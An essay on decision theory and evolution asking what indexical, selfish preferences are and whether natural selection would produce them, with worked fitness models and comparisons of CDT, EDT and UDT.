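# Whether Natural Selection Explains Selfish Preferences, and Which Decision Theories It Would Keep

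## What an indexical preference is, and why selfishness needs explaining

Most people care more about themselves than about anyone else, except sometimes close relatives. One biological explanation is that an animal that neglected its own food and safety would leave few descendants. Selfishness also raises a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and wants. Theorists who tried to specify a selfish agent's wants precisely enough to program them found that "I want things to go well for me" doesn't rank states of the world until someone specifies who "me" is. We therefore need to explain what kind of preference selfishness is and how creatures that start life with no information about who they are come to have it. This includes asking whether natural selection would produce it when acting on creatures whose preferences don't refer to anyone in particular.

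### Two copies and one reward

An indexical preference is one that its holder can state only with a word such as "I", "here" or "now", so two identical agents in different places want different things. A non-indexical preference is over whole states of the world, and two agents can share it exactly.

Suppose a machine duplicates a woman and puts the duplicates in two identical rooms, A and B. They have the same memories, the same tastes and, for the moment, the same thoughts. An experimenter has £100 to give to one of them and asks each whom he should pay. Both answer "me", and the brain processes behind their answers are the same. Yet the woman in room A prefers the outcome in which room A gets the money, and the woman in room B prefers the one in which room B gets it. If both cared only about a hospital, and either would give it the money, they would have no reason to disagree about who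 gets paid.

A non-indexical preference can be written as a utility function u(w), which assigns a number to each complete state of the world w. An indexical preference needs a second argument, u(w, i), where i is the position from which the agent looks at the world. Suppose w_A is the world in which room A gets the money and w_B is the world in which room B gets it. A selfish duplicate's function gives u(w_A, A) = 100 and u(w_A, B) = 0, and the reverse for w_B. Both women have this same function, but they prefer different worlds because the woman in room A uses i = A and the woman in room B uses i = B.

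Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, separates preferences in pronoun form from preferences in referent form. Two nationalists may both believe "my country right or wrong" and still go to war with each other. When the pronoun is replaced by its referent, one belief is about France and the other is about Prussia, so the two men no longer believe the same thing. Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code*, applies the point to software. Two copies of a program whose goal is to gain resources will push a shared environment in different directions, because each tries to enrich itself. Robert Miles, in a reply to Skalse, attributes this to source code being able to use a concept such as "me". The apparent utility function in the code is only a template for one until somebody specifies which machine is running it.

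A non-indexical preference can be unkind, and even selfish in the everyday sense. One of Armstrong's examples is an agent devoted to increasing the number of paperclips, who would sacrifice everyone's life and pleasure, including her own, for that goal. He also uses Sleeping Beauty, the subject of a thought experiment in which an amnesia drug or a duplicating machine leaves several versions of one person. One of his Beauties would rather eat a chocolate bar herself than let Cinderella have it, but does not mind which Sleeping Beauty eats it. Cinderella would call her selfish, but Beauty's copies would not object, since they all rank the outcomes the same way. She favours a kind of person, and every member of that kind can share her preference. In a world without duplicates, nobody could tell her from a thoroughgoing egoist. Biology has many partial duplicates, such as siblings and other bearers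 of the same gene, and there the difference between favouring oneself and favouring one's kind shows up in behaviour.

### Wei Dai's puzzle

Wei Dai (2011) posted *Where do selfish values come from?* on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and artificial intelligence. He assumed that people are at least partly selfish and asked how anyone would program selfishness. He wrote that each human apparently cares about himself more than about others, which is puzzling because no newborn's brain can already contain a description of the person it belongs to.

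A person's brain grows from a genome that evolved in other people. The genome can carry information about what holds for people in general, such as that falling hurts and that faces are worth watching, but not about which baby this one is, what he will look like in a mirror or what name he will answer to. Identical twins, for example, grow from the same genome, so if each grows up looking after himself first, nothing in that genome can have singled out either of them. Whatever people inherit that makes them selfish has to be the same in everybody and still favour a different person in each.

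One commenter objected that caring about a particular individual is easy to explain, since a designer can write that individual's welfare into a utility function like anything else. Wei Dai answered that he meant, more narrowly, caring about a particular individual "that happens to be myself". Napoleon's valets can all want him to prosper, so that preference doesn't depend on who holds it. An account of selfishness has to explain how Napoleon's own brain came to favour Napoleon, when the same brain would have favoured the boy next door if it had been his.

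### Three ways to build a selfish agent

Decision theory, on Wei Dai's count, knows three designs for an agent that favours itself.

The perception design makes the agent's utility depend on its own perceptions. This design is modelled on AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an intelligent agent. AIXI predicts its future inputs by weighing every computable hypothesis about where they come from, and it acts to maximise the reward in its input stream. If there is one AIXI in each of two rooms, each tries to maximise the reward in its own input stream, and neither needs a description of itself to do so. A commenter pointed out that AIXI couldn't hold an accurate description of itself, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not.

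At the agent's creation, the fixed design gives it a permanent utility function over states of the world. The function contains a description detailed enough to pick the agent out. Such a preference is non-indexical. It amounts to "let the person with these features prosper", and anyone else could adopt it. But as *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) points out, when a utility function applies to the whole history of the world, a structure cannot have preferences about its own happiness without also having them about identical structures. A description that fits the woman in room A also fits the woman in room B. Adding "in room A" would separate them, but the designer would then have to write a different description into each woman, and they would no longer be exact duplicates.

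An agent with the narrowing design begins by caring about everyone impartially, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. Suppose it starts with eight people, including itself. When it sees a blue wall, it stops caring about the four who don't see one. Hearing a bell leaves two people, and feeling a draught from the left leaves only the agent. Thirty-three observations, each shared by half of the remaining people, would reduce eight billion people to one. The agent doesn't need a description of itself at birth, because it gets one from its observations.

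Wei Dai then asked which of these designs are reflectively consistent, meaning that the agent would not choose to rewrite its own values or decision theory. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study a closely related property called "tiling". They look for conditions under which an agent maintains its properties over time, and sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory.

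An agent of the fixed design passes Wei Dai's test because nothing it observes changes what it wants, so its later self pursues the same goals as its earlier self. But no human can have started life with this design, because a newborn lacks the description it requires. A newborn could have the perception design or the narrowing design, but both fail the test. Wei Dai's evidence was that agents of these two designs refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a predictor asks for money if a coin lands one way and, if it lands the other way, rewards only an agent who would have paid. Before the toss, they would have wanted to be agents who pay. He concluded that if humans are selfish, they either have the perception or narrowing design now, or once had one of them and have since rewritten themselves into the fixed design.

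It is less certain than this suggests that AIXI refuses. Commenters doubted that anyone could state the problem to AIXI, because its hypotheses are about programs and input sequences and don't explicitly include coins or predictors. Wei Dai replied with a simplified AIXI that considers only two environments, one for each result of the coin toss, and this version does refuse. AIXI is still a strange case to build on, and Wei Dai also had a plainer one.

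### An egoist about to be copied

In reply to a commenter, *Where do selfish values come from?* gives another objection to the perception design besides counterfactual mugging, using an example about copying. An egoist of the perception design is told that a machine is about to copy him. One of the copies, Left, will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for himself and 2 units for the other copy, Right.

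Before he is copied, the egoist has no reason to favor either copy. If he thinks he is equally likely to wake up as Left or as Right, the expected value to him of Left taking the pleasure is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and the expected value of Left giving it away is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. If he instead regards both copies as his future and adds up their pleasure, taking is worth 1 and giving is worth 2. Either way, he hopes Left will give. But once Left wakes up, his utility function counts only the pleasure reaching his own nerves, so he takes the pleasure because taking is worth 1 to him and giving is worth 0.

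When the original made the plan, he knew that one copy would find himself to be Left and what that copy would face, so the conflict does not come from a surprise about the world. It also does not depend on the particular numbers. Suppose Left loses c units by giving and Right gains b. On both ways of counting, the original wants Left to give whenever b is greater than c, but Left never wants to. On the first way of counting, the original would trade up to half a unit for a device that forces Left to give.

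An agent of the narrowing design runs into the same trouble in a slightly different way. Both copies have observed everything the original has, so his concern covers both. His concern splits when the copies first see something that differs between the two rooms.

If the original could edit himself, he would adopt a fixed function that gives weight to both copies, whichever of them he turns out to be. If he is a complete egoist, he would still give strangers no weight, because freezing his values doesn't add any concern for them. Wei Dai wondered whether freezing is the right fix for a human. On the theories he was considering, an AI would judge its decision theory by that same theory and keep a static copy of its present values. A person might instead decide that the mistake was letting observations change his values, and try to return them to an earlier state. If an agent of the narrowing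 design returned his values to their state before his first observation, he would no longer be selfish at all. Or a person might keep his inconsistent decision theory because he would find any other too alien. Wei Dai said he did not know what to conclude. Armstrong said more firmly that selfishness "is not a stable concept", because agents who can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so.

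Not everyone regards the inconsistency as a fault. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, takes up Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, according to which "you" at different moments are no more a single decision-maker than you and other people are. On this view, the original and Left are two agents with conflicting interests, and neither reasons badly. The prediction still holds that an original who can bind Left will do so, much as he would lock up his money to keep it from a stranger. Human selfishness may persist partly because people cannot edit their brains.

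### Pointers and nerves

Several commenters thought the puzzle was easier than Wei Dai had made it. One argued that a brain doesn't need a description of itself if it holds a pointer that means, in effect, "whoever this body is". He compared the pointer to a file offset, a number in a computer's memory that marks a position in its files. Copying the number to another computer changes which data it picks out, but moving the whole computer does not. Another added that telling oneself apart from others "at a low, instinctive level" is enough, though this falls well short of a detailed self-description.

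The reply does explain how every baby can inherit the same pointer and yet favour a different person, as the case of the twins requires. But the pointer is just the i in u(w, i), and having one does not make a human an agent of the fixed design. When the machine copies the egoist, it copies his pointer too. Each copy's pointer then picks out that copy, Left or Right, so the original's plan fails as before. He could save the plan only by replacing the pointer, before the copying, with a list of the people he wants it to cover. A reflectively consistent agent would not need to rewrite its preferences in this way.

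It is also not obvious what "this body" or "me" should refer to once copies exist. Armstrong gives a case in which the answer affects how much someone should pay for a coupon. If a fair coin lands tails, a machine creates both Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except for their labels. If it lands heads, the machine creates only one of them, with equal chances. The probabilities are 1/4 for Beauty alone, 1/4 for Snow White alone and 1/2 for both. Anyone created can buy, for £X, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

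If Beauty identifies herself with one physical individual, the world with Snow White alone counts for nothing, and the policy of buying is worth −X/4 + (1 − X)/2 to her. That is positive for any price below £2/3. If she goes by psychological continuity, she also counts a lone Snow White as herself, and buying is worth −X/4 − X/4 + (1 − X)/2, which is positive only below £1/2. On either view, she does not care about Snow White when both exist. So two agents who would both call themselves selfish, with the same evidence and the same coupon, would pay different maximum prices. Armstrong suspects that intuition has little to offer here. A sense of personal identity is useful, since people who expected someone else to suffer the fall might jump from a window, but duplication and amnesia played no part in the history that gave people this sense.

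Another commenter thought selfishness needed no explanation, because people are "plumbed into" their own nervous systems, feel only their own pleasures and pains, and tend to be concerned about those. He found it odd that anyone worries about pains they cannot feel. Wei Dai answered that this was the perception design and had the same problems. It also describes what people want imperfectly. A participant in the same discussion said that he might care about the number of ducks in a pond near where he grew up, and that believing there were many would not satisfy him, since a drug could give him that belief. Parents who buy life insurance pay for something that will happen after their last perception. At least some human preferences are about the world, and having separate nervous systems does not explain why some of those preferences are selfish.

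A third commenter sketched how self-concern might develop in a child. The infant first forms the concept of a person, a being with a body and a mind, and applies it to both itself and others. It then learns concern for each through reward and punishment. It experiences other people's feelings through emotional contagion, the tendency to feel what one sees others feel. In a typical human, contagion is weaker than feeling something first-hand, so concern for others grows more slowly than concern for self. A commenter also suggested that people's values are not selfish, and that people instead act on a false background assumption that others' experiences are less real than their own. This commenter doubted that neuroscience alone could determine whether people have selfish values or make this false assumption. The distinction matters little to an explanation based on selection if both lead to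 the same behaviour.

These replies explain how a brain with no description of its owner can come to favour him, but not why brains of that sort exist rather than others. A genome could in principle have built a pointer to the nearest person or the youngest person in sight, or built emotional contagion at full strength. Wei Dai assumed that evolution had made people selfish, and asked only how the selfishness works and whether a reflective agent would keep it. One participant argued from selection that if preferences start out random, the selfish ones are those that survive. Judging that argument requires a few terms from biology and decision theory.

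### Fitness, stability and the prisoner's dilemma

Fitness is the expected number of copies or offspring that an agent leaves. It doesn't measure what the agent wants, and someone with no wish for children may still have many. Biologists also define altruism in terms of fitness, as behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, whatever the motive. An altruistic preference, by contrast, is a wish for another's good, and it may or may not lead to altruism in the biologist's sense.

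The standard test case for both subjects is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two players meet once, and each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

A player always gets more by defecting, 2 units more if the other player cooperates and 1 unit more if the other player defects. But if both defect, each gets 1 unit instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

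Read the payoffs as fitness and the game becomes a small model of evolution. A strategy, preference or decision theory is evolutionarily stable if rare mutants cannot displace it once nearly everyone has it. For strategies, let E(S, T) stand for the payoff to a player of S who meets a player of T, in a large population that pairs off at random. Then S is stable if, for every rival T, one of two conditions holds:

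1. E(S, S) > E(T, S): against the common type, the common type does better than the mutant.
2. E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T): the two do equally well against the common type, and the common type does better against the mutant.

The conditions come in this order because a rare mutant almost always meets the common type. Its occasional meetings with other mutants matter only if its encounters with the common type produce a tie. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection satisfies the first condition against cooperation, because a defector earns 1 against a defector and a cooperator earns 0. Cooperation satisfies neither condition, because a lone defector among cooperators earns 5 while they earn 3. If a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators average 3x and defectors average 5x + 1 × (1 − x) = 1 + 4x, so defectors lead by 1 + x at any mixture.

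### Three decision theories

The same table separates two of the main theories of rational choice. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects are best. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. Suppose each plays the dilemma against an exact copy of himself and cares only about his own payoff. The causal theorist reasons that his choice doesn't affect his copy's, and that defecting gives him more whether the copy cooperates or defects. His copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1. The evidential theorist reasons that his copy will almost certainly make the same choice he does. Cooperating would be news of a payoff of 3 and defecting of only 1, so he and his copy both cooperate. Armstrong describes the same split among Sleeping Beauties, who can be fairly sure that their copies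 will decide as they do. A causal theorist ignores this fact because she does not cause the other decisions, while an evidential theorist uses it.

An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's own proposal, adopts the policy that looked best before he observed anything, and keeps to it whatever he then observes. In *Updateless Decision Theory*, abramdemski and JoshuaFox present it as a response to dynamic inconsistency, which means having conflicting desires at different times. Their example is a person who values a reward in inverse proportion to the delay. For him $100 in one week is as good as $200 in two. A year earlier he much prefers the $200, but when the $100 is half a week away he prefers that, because 100 ÷ 0.5 is 200 and 200 ÷ 1.5 is only about 133. He abandons his earlier plan as time passes, as the egoist did when he learned which copy he was.

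*Another attempt to explain UDT* says that until you learn which copy you are, "You're all your copies at once". Because UDT is updateless, learning this later doesn't change your choice. The three theories therefore divide differently in the copying example than in the dilemma. Left knows that he is Left, and Right has no choice to make, so a selfish Left takes the 1 unit under either CDT or EDT. An updateless agent whose utility function counts both copies equally decides before the copying, when giving is worth 2 and taking is worth 1, so Left gives.

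That result depends on the utility function as well as on the theory. UDT requires a function over whole states of the world that stays the same whatever the agent observes, but the function need not treat copies equally. If it counted only the person in the left-hand room, Left would take the 1 unit and no later self would regret the policy. UDT does not allow a preference whose object changes as the agent learns who he is, so it cannot account for human selfishness unless a fixed preference can stand in for the changing one. CDT has a different difficulty. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* argues that a causal theorist who expects to face problems like counterfactual mugging, and does so before the predictions are made, will rewrite himself to follow UDT.

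Preferences and decision theories are thus separate, but different combinations of them can produce the same behavior. Suppose a causal theorist is altruistic and values the sum of both players' payoffs. If the other player cooperates, the total is 6 if he cooperates and 5 if he defects. If the other player defects, the totals are 5 and 2. He therefore cooperates in either case, and when he meets another like himself both get 3, just as two selfish evidential theorists do when they know they are copies. The two types behave differently against a committed defector. The altruist still cooperates and gets 0, while the selfish evidential theorist defects and gets 1, because his choice is no evidence about what such an opponent will do.

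## How selection could turn random impartial preferences into selfish ones

The argument from selection appears in a comment on *Where do selfish values come from?*. The commenter imagined agents that may each die or leave one descendant. A parent dies as soon as it reproduces, which rules out help between living relatives. Each agent can devote some effort to raising or lowering anyone's chances of survival, including its own, and is equally good at affecting everyone's. The agents start with many different rules for using that effort. The commenter expected that after a few generations, most survivors would devote all their effort to themselves, and the rest would be in a few small groups whose members help one another.

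In a later reply, the commenter explained how the thought experiment bore on Wei Dai's puzzle. "A utility function with an index pointing to myself" could arise among agents whose preferences began at random and contained no such index. The commenter thought selfishness would be less mysterious if it arose that way.

The comment gives no numbers and describes the change as a single step, but the argument is easier to check in two stages. First, selection favours agents that want more bearers of a trait they happen to carry, which is still a non-indexical preference. Then, within that population, agents that keep their effort for themselves spread.

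### Stage one: from random targets to loyalty

Suppose a large population is divided equally among bearers of four visible, heritable traits, A, B, C and D. Each group also inherits a preference, assigned by chance. A-bearers want there to be more A-bearers, and B-bearers want there to be more B-bearers. C-bearers want there to be more shiny stones. D-bearers want there to be more A-bearers. None of these preferences refers to the agent who holds it, and A-bearers and D-bearers want exactly the same thing.

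An agent that gets no help has one offspring on average. Each helper adds 0.3 expected offspring to the type it favours, spread evenly over that type's members. There are as many A-bearers as D-bearers, so the average A-bearer receives 0.3 from its own type and 0.3 from D, giving it a fitness of 1.6. B-bearers receive help only from their own type, so their fitness is 1.3. C-bearers and D-bearers receive no help, so their fitness is 1.

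| Type | Wants more | Fitness at the start | Share at the start | After 1 generation | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | A-bearers | 1.6 | 25% | 32.7% | 62.7% |
| **B** | B-bearers | 1.3 | 25% | 26.5% | 32.5% |
| **C** | shiny stones | 1 | 25% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| **D** | A-bearers | 1 | 25% | 20.4% | 2.4% |

A outgrows B only because D happens to favour A. A's own trait gives it no selective advantage over B's. If each type starts with one unit of population, then after n generations B has 1.3ⁿ units, C and D still have one each, and A has 2 × 1.3ⁿ − 1. As D becomes a negligible part of the population, A's fitness falls towards 1.3, the same as B's, and A approaches twice B's size.

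A preference is type-loyal if it is a non-indexical preference for more bearers of a given heritable trait to exist. A, B and D all have type-loyal preferences, but D-bearers favor a trait they lack, and their preference disappears along with them. Selection keeps type-loyal preferences only in agents that carry the trait they favor.

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, warns against a mistake that D illustrates. Someone whose actions spread the use of the colour purple is losing the evolutionary game, though he may think he is winning, if purple doesn't help reproduce the other elements that made him promote it. Once those elements have dwindled, purple will dwindle too. In the model, D-bearers get what they want, since A-bearers multiply, but D-bearers make up a shrinking share of the agents who want it.

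General benevolence does no better under selection than a taste for shiny stones. Suppose a fifth type wanted more creatures of every kind and spread its help evenly over the whole population. Its help would raise everyone's fitness by the same amount, so the benevolent type would have the same fitness as C and decline at the same rate. Selection therefore removes impartial concern for everyone before any agent is selfish.

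The model starts with half the population loyal to their own trait, which is unrealistically high because a preference drawn at random from a long list of possible targets would almost never match the trait of the agent that holds it. But a lower starting share only delays the result. If there is initially one loyal agent for every million others, and loyal agents find one another to help, the ratio of loyal agents to others grows by a factor of 1.3 each generation, and they catch up after 53 generations.

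### Stage two: from loyalty to selfishness

In a population of only loyal A-bearers, each has a fitness of 1.3. Suppose an agent is worse at helping itself than at helping others, as an animal is at grooming its own back or keeping watch while it sleeps, so that effort spent on itself gives it only 0.2 more offspring. A loyal agent who spends its effort on others gives up that 0.2 so that they can gain 0.3, which is altruism in the biologist's sense. This is also the right choice for an agent that wants there to be more A-bearers.

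A mutant appears that still carries trait A but keeps its effort. The others help it as they help every A-bearer, so its fitness is 1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5 against their 1.3. If mutants make up a share s of the population, there are fewer helpers, and everyone receives 0.3 × (1 − s). The two fitnesses are then:

- loyal: 1 + 0.3 × (1 − s)
- selfish: 1 + 0.3 × (1 − s) + 0.2

Selfish agents' fitness is 0.2 higher than loyal agents' at every value of s. If they begin as one agent in a thousand, they make up half the population in just under fifty generations. Average fitness is 1.3 − 0.1s, so it falls as they spread, reaching 1.2 when everyone is selfish. The agents are then in a many-player prisoner's dilemma, where each would leave more offspring if all were loyal, but none can gain by being loyal alone.

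The result assumes one well-mixed population whose loyal members cannot tell a selfish A-bearer from a loyal one. The mutant may spread more slowly, or not at all, if the population is split into separate groups or if loyal members can recognise the mutant.

The mutants all inherit the same rule for spending effort, but each favours a different animal, so their preference is indexical. The loyal agents they displace all rank the outcomes the same way.

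### Why a pointer outlasts a fixed target

A mutation might instead have made an animal selfish by giving it a fixed target. Suppose a genome happened to contain a full description of the animal that carried it and a wish for that animal to prosper. The first holder would have a fitness of 1.5, like any selfish mutant. But its offspring would inherit the description of their parent, and under the phoenix rule the parent is dead. They would therefore help nobody, including other A-bearers, and have a fitness of 1.3. If parents lived on, the offspring would work for them instead. A pointer, which picks out whichever creature holds it, would give the offspring a fitness of 1.5 too.

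Fixed loyalty to a trait lasts longer than fixed loyalty to an individual, because many creatures carry the trait and pass it on, but it fails when the trait changes. Suppose the marker A mutates into A′ in one agent, but the agent's preference stays the same. The agent still wants more A-bearers, but they no longer recognise it as one of them. Like D, it now helps a type that doesn't help it in return.

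The table compares a fixed loyalty with two indexical preferences. In the middle column, the agent is the only bearer of A′, and everyone else helps only A-bearers.

| What the agent wants | Fitness among loyal A-bearers | Fitness as the only A′-bearer | Fitness when all bear A′ and share the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More A-bearers** | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **More bearers of whatever trait I carry** | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
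| **More offspring for me** | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

An agent that wants more bearers of whatever trait it carries does as well as one with a fixed loyalty until its trait changes, and better afterwards. While it is the only bearer of the new trait, A′, it spends its effort on itself and grows at 1.2, the same rate as an agent that wants offspring for itself. Its descendants can then help one another. After ten generations, a lineage that grows at 1.2 is about six times as large as one that grows at 1.0, and a lineage that grows at 1.3 is nearly fourteen times as large. Visible traits change over evolutionary time, so any lineage that lasts long enough goes through such a change.

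A preference can therefore be indexical without being selfish. Parents who want the best for "my children" have an indexical preference, because other parents with the same preference favour different children. Mutation in the trait explains why indexical preferences outlast non-indexical ones. They narrow from "my kind" to "me" for a different reason: an agent who accepts help without giving any has more offspring than the agents who help it.

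### Creatures that want food rather than copies

Animals want food, warmth, sex and company, but they don't seem to want copies of anything. People who enjoy sex often try to avoid having children. An argument about agents that try to multiply a type might therefore seem not to apply to real animals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, asks in *Thou Art Godshatter* why brains capable of inventing condoms do not just want inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of reproductive success that also counts an animal's effect on its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. He thinks a creature devoted to inclusive fitness is possible in principle. It would eat because it had worked out that eating leads to offspring, and it would give up sweets once they did more harm than good. But natural selection can't redesign a brain from scratch, and learning from rewards came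 millions of years before long-range planning. No early animal could work out that eating fat in autumn would help it survive the winter and breed in spring. Selection instead produced brains that found fat pleasant, and the pleasure came soon enough after eating for the animal to learn from it. When some brains later became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding.

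Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, argue that wanting food for its own sake can be the best arrangement available, even for a creature that reasons well. They use a metaphor in which selection is a principal, called Nature, who chooses an individual's utility function. Evolutionary history contains information, s, about long-standing facts, such as that fatty food is a vital source of energy. The individual has local information, t, such as where the prey is today and how strong it looks. His action x and the true state of the world σ determine his fitness y.

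If the individual knew s as well as t, Nature could give him the utility function U = y and leave the rest to him. But nobody is born knowing that a partner's immune system affects the health of their children, although people with compatible immune systems apparently smell good to each other. If utility could depend on every local circumstance, Nature could instead attach a utility of 1 to the right act in each situation and 0 to all others. That would make the individual an automaton with an immense list of instructions. Rayo and Robson regard both arrangements as unrealistic. They prove that, under certain conditions on how actions and circumstances affect fitness, a simpler function leads the individual to the best act:

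U = y + α(x, s)

The added term α assigns a value to the act itself and contains information from evolutionary history that the individual lacks.

To illustrate the formula, suppose an individual forages for x hours and his fitness is y = σx − x²/2, where σ is how much an hour's food is worth. Local signs lead him to expect σ = 3, so if he cared only about offspring, he would forage for 3 hours. Ancestral experience has established that food is worth 2 more than such signs suggest, so 5 hours is best. If his utility function is y + 2x, he maximises 3x − x²/2 + 2x and chooses 5 hours. By his own estimate he is sacrificing fitness, since he expects 2.5 instead of the 4.5 he would get from 3 hours. If σ is really 5, however, his fitness is 12.5 instead of 10.5.

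Such a creature will eat even when it believes that doing so will leave it with fewer offspring. As long as conditions stay the same, eating actually leaves it with more. When conditions change, it keeps its taste for food even though eating may no longer increase its offspring. Rayo and Robson cite the demographic transition, in which incomes rose and fertility fell, as evidence that people now have fewer children in exchange for other goods. They also find that inherited information should get more weight when it is precise relative to what the individual can learn for himself.

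A creature's own identity is local information of this kind. Over the long history of the species, eating has been good for whoever eats, and each animal can sense where the food is and which mouth it can put the food in. The genome can therefore contain the general rule, while the animal's position in the world determines the particular beneficiary. Rayo and Robson assume from the start that y is the individual's own fitness, so the two-stage argument is needed to explain why the beneficiary should be the animal itself. That argument works the same way if we replace "more A-bearers" with "more food for A-bearers" and "more offspring for me" with "more food for me", provided that food still turns into offspring.

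### Whether wants follow fitness

That proviso is open to doubt, because some economists have concluded that there is no general connection between how much evolved creatures like an act and how much it raises their fitness. The idea began with Samuelson and Swinkels, who asked why creatures have likes and dislikes at all. A creature that perfectly predicted how its acts would affect its fitness would not need them, but real creatures make errors. Suppose one act is better than another by 0.05 expected offspring, and a creature estimates the difference at 0.02. An inborn liking worth 0.03 would exactly correct the error. If likings only correct errors, and the errors fall at random, then creatures will be as likely to dislike a beneficial act as to like it.

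Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that likings make up for errors in prediction but deny that those errors must be random. If animals underestimate both the benefits of good acts and the harms of bad ones, the corrections will be positive for good acts and negative for bad ones. They also suspect that feelings evolved before prediction. Animals guided only by feelings would have died out unless they liked what was good for them, so prediction would have developed in animals that already had suitable likings.

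Korb and Brumley tested this in a simulation on a 41-by-41 grid, starting with 40 agents. Each agent repeatedly chose between a target act and an alternative. It inherited a liking for the target act and estimates of how likely each act was to produce an offspring. It chose the target act whenever the estimated advantage plus the liking exceeded zero. A successful act put an offspring, with slightly mutated values, into a random neighbouring cell unless that cell was occupied. They ran each setting 30 times for 501 steps.

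In one experiment, only the likings could evolve. The average correlation between an agent's liking and its number of offspring was −0.0125 when the agents overrated the target act, about zero when they judged it correctly, and 0.012 when they underrated it. Korb and Brumley conclude that a positive, a negative or no association can evolve, depending on circumstances. The correlations in the two cases with errors are statistically distinguishable from zero, but tiny. The theory also doesn't easily explain the positive one. In the published settings, the agents in that case underrate both acts by 0.01, so they judge the difference between the acts correctly and a liking has no error in that difference to correct.

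The other experiment let estimates evolve too, and varied whether likings or estimates began to evolve first. Among agents that started by underrating the target act, the final liking averaged 0.84 when likings evolved from the start and estimates only from step 150, 0.63 when both evolved from the start, and 0.40 when estimates began to evolve first. This fits the idea that feelings came first and stayed. But strong likings also evolved among agents that started by overrating the act, averaging 0.72 when estimates never evolved, even though a liking that corrected this error would have been negative.

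The decision rule probably accounts for this. The agents began with an estimate of 0.1 for the alternative, and any agent with that estimate chose the target act if its liking was above 0.1, even if it expected little from the act. Agents with likings of 0.2 and 0.9 would therefore make the same choice and leave the same number of offspring on average. Selection could favour likings above 0.1 over those below it, but could do little to favour one liking above 0.1 over another.

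### Many preferences, one behaviour

The two-stage argument has the same difficulty, because selection acts on behavior and many utility functions lead to the same behavior. The phoenix thought experiment began with agents that had "no goals", only rules for spending effort, and the commenter later described those rules as preferences. In the running model, a selfish mutant has a fitness of 1.5 among loyal agents whether it wants more offspring, its own pleasure, or a full stomach for whichever animal it happens to be.

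Even a non-indexical preference can produce selfish behavior. Suppose two creatures both want each creature to spend its own effort on itself. They rank all states of the world the same way, but each controls only its own effort, so each keeps it, as an egoist would. If keeping or giving away effort were the only choice animals faced, selection could not favor egoists over these creatures, or the reverse.

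Animals face many other choices. Suppose an agent can also take food from a neighbour, which adds 0.1 to its own number of offspring at the neighbour's expense. An egoist takes the food and has a fitness of 1.3 instead of 1.2. The moralist leaves it, since it wants its neighbour's effort to benefit the neighbour. Each new kind of choice eliminates some of the preferences that had matched selfishness until then. Selection establishes a set of preferences that agree on the choices ancestors actually faced.

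Hanson expects that, to the extent a brain's beliefs and values combine as expected utility theory describes, the brain will behave roughly as if it had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. He limits this claim to the environments in which selection took place. A commenter on *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* worries that if evolution ran again under similar pressures, it might produce different values that lead to similar fitness, or even similar behaviour.

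The copying machine in Wei Dai's example lies well outside those environments. An agent that values only its own perceptions and one whose concern narrows with each observation may behave the same way if neither is ever copied. Selection is therefore little help in choosing between Wei Dai's designs, though it explains why some design that favours its holder is common.

Selection may also rule out some preferences because they are too complex. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton study agents that act by maximising a subjective utility function, and they count complexity as a disadvantage. If storing more information puts a brain at a disadvantage, a single pointer is better than a separate instruction for each situation in which selfishness helps.

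Hanson expects simplicity to matter much more in the future. Human values are now "a big mess of opaque habits and desires", but he predicts that with enough further selection our descendants will know, directly and abstractly, that they value having more descendants. A simple goal would help them decide what to do in varied and changing environments. He thinks this holds for both biological and artificial descendants, and under any government that allows selection. If a state decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who sought influence over the state. One reader who commented on *On Evolved Values* agreed about the direction but objected to "more descendants" as the measure, since biological selection also acts through relatives who are not descendants.

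Even a goal this abstract would contain a pointer to the creature that holds it. Two of Hanson's future creatures could describe their values in the same words and still compete, because each would want the descendants to be its own. Hanson allows that selection may have many equilibria, in some of which the pursuit of reproduction would also serve other values, but he doubts that anyone could maintain such conditions for long. The only alternative he sees is to stop evolution, which would take a strong civilisation-wide government and might end in slow decay. Yudkowsky also thinks that a billion more years of selection might produce creatures that care only about fitness, and he is glad that this hasn't happened yet.

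### Preferences that never began at random

No population of animals ever started with random preferences about things like shiny stones and other creatures' traits. Spurrett argues in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* that information about the world is useless to an organism unless something in it also ranks its possible actions. The earliest rankings must have concerned acts that a particular body could perform, in response to signals from that body. Hunger, for example, comes from an animal's own gut and sets its own legs moving. Anatomy builds a pointer to the animal itself into such a ranking, long before any creature can represent a state of the world and want it.

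*Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory* says that self-regard came first in evolution. At that stage, what is valuable to an organism is whatever benefits its own fitness. Kin selection, reciprocal altruism and group selection later extend this to include selected others, and in humans cultural selection eventually extends it to everyone. This order is more plausible as history than one in which loyalty to a type came before selfishness. But the thesis defines value by its effect on the organism's fitness, so self-regard comes first partly by definition.

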